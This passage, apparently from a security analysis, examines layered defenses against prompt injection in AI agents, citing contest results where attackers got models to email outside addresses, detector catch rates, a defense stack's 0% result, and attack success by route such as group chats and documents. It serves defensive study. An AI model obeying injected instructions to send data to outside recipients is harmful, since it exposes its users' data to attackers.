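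The trade-off has limits, because a patient attacker needs only one message that both evades the defense and makes the model call the tool correctly. Of the roughly 29,000 distinct messages that made the model call the tool correctly, about 3,000 also evaded whatever defense was in place. That ratio of roughly one in ten mixes easy and hard levels and depends on what participants chose to try.

The participants had some advantages over a real outsider. They knew which defenses were in place, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and faced no penalty for failing. But they couldn't see the model's answer or the exact marks used for spotlighting. All the defenses in the stack were probabilistic, and every level required an email to an outside address. The contest therefore couldn't measure how much protection a simple allow-list of recipients would have added, which is what many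 companies most need to know.

The detectors also differed in quality. The text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of attacks, while the judge caught 99.4% and forced attackers to make five to six times as many attempts. Suppose a company already uses such a judge, which misses 0.6% of attacks. Adding a text classifier that catches two thirds of attacks would lower the misses to about 0.2% if the two detectors were independent, and to 0% at best. The organizers had set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of clean emails, so the classifier might still block several clean emails in 100 that the judge would have allowed. For most companies, that would not be worth the small gain in attacks caught. It may still be worth running the classifier first to save the cost of running the judge on obvious attacks.

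### Why a perfect stack score can be uninformative

LivePI's defense, which combines an input filter with a policy on tool calls, reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex from 46 of 169 (27.2%) to zero.

The main results don't give a score for either part alone, so the 0% can't show how much combining them adds. If the policy would have stopped all 46 attacks by itself, the filter added nothing to this result. The design makes that quite likely, because the filter only raises a signal and the policy makes every decision. The design also links the two layers, because when the filter misses an attack, the policy has one less signal for judging the tool call that follows.

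Zhao and colleagues wrote seven custom rules for the resources in their test, such as the agent's cryptocurrency wallet. They also counted an attack as stopped when the policy asked a person for approval, so the 0% assumes that the person says no. Even taken at face value, stopping 46 of 46 attacks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level, provided future attacks resemble these. A team can find out which layer matters by removing one at a time. A four-layer stack takes five test runs, one with every layer on and four with a different layer removed each time.

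### How stacks decay in use

A published test measures a stack with every layer switched on and every attack going through it. In daily use, a layer may cover only part of the traffic. If the first layer lets through a share *a* of attacks, and the second works on a share *c* of the traffic, the overall pass rate is

$$cJ + (1 - c)a.$$

With *a* at 10%, *J* at 1% and the second layer working on 80% of the traffic, 2.8% of attacks get through, almost three times the tested rate. Even a perfect second layer couldn't bring that below 2%. The team would gain more from getting the second layer to work on the other 20% of the traffic than from using a better detector.

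False alarms are one reason coverage shrinks. Three detectors that each flag just under 5% of clean emails will together flag about 14% if their errors are independent. Somebody who gets 100 clean emails a day would lose or have to check about 14. The team will probably respond by raising a threshold, exempting a department or setting one detector to log without blocking. Any of these may be sensible, but the supplier's figures for the stack will no longer apply.

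A low interruption rate per tool call can also mean a higher rate per task for the person doing the work. LivePI's policy interrupted only 1% of harmless tool calls, but those nine interruptions occurred in a set of 123 tasks, so up to 7% of the tasks may have stopped for a block or an approval. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent has more sensitive resources or more custom rules. Web operators abandoned CSP for similar reasons, and researchers could count them because every site's policy is public. No one seems to have published how many companies have turned off a prompt injection detector or left it in log-only mode.

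Other gaps exist from the first day. Attackers could bypass many web firewalls by reaching a site's own servers directly. A newer example involves a serious flaw in how Node.js, the software that runs many web applications, unpacked compressed data. Its developers fixed the flaw in October 2026. Firerun's *Node.js Brotli Bug Allows RCE, and Vercel's WAF Only Covers Inbound* (2026) reports that Vercel's firewall rules covered requests coming in to a site, but not data the site fetched from other servers.

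AI agents fetch outside data constantly, so they can easily have the same gap. LivePI's results varied so much by attack route that an average would hide the problem. With GPT-5.3-Codex, 100% of attacks succeeded in group chats, 34% in local documents, 20% in email and 0% in public code snippets. There is no public survey of such gaps in deployed assistants comparable to the 2015 count of exposed web servers.

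A model update can change several layers at once, particularly if the same model answers the user and judges the answers. Spotlighting lost much of its effect between versions of Gemini. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on other models, and 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, where fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded on earlier benchmarks. They also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful ones. Ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90, nine times as many, on GPT-5.4-mini. These models are now old, but a company that switches to a newer, smaller and cheaper model today could see a similar increase in successful attacks.

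Suppliers publish test results when they release a model, but hardly anyone publishes results for the same stack before and after an update, so each company has to make that comparison itself. The count of attacks stopped by the later layers gives some warning between tests, because a sudden rise means an earlier layer has started to miss more or more attacks are arriving. A count of zero is harder to interpret. The recipient check may have had nothing to stop all month, or a software update may have disconnected it. The team could find out which by sending a harmless test message through each route every week, bypassing the earlier layers.
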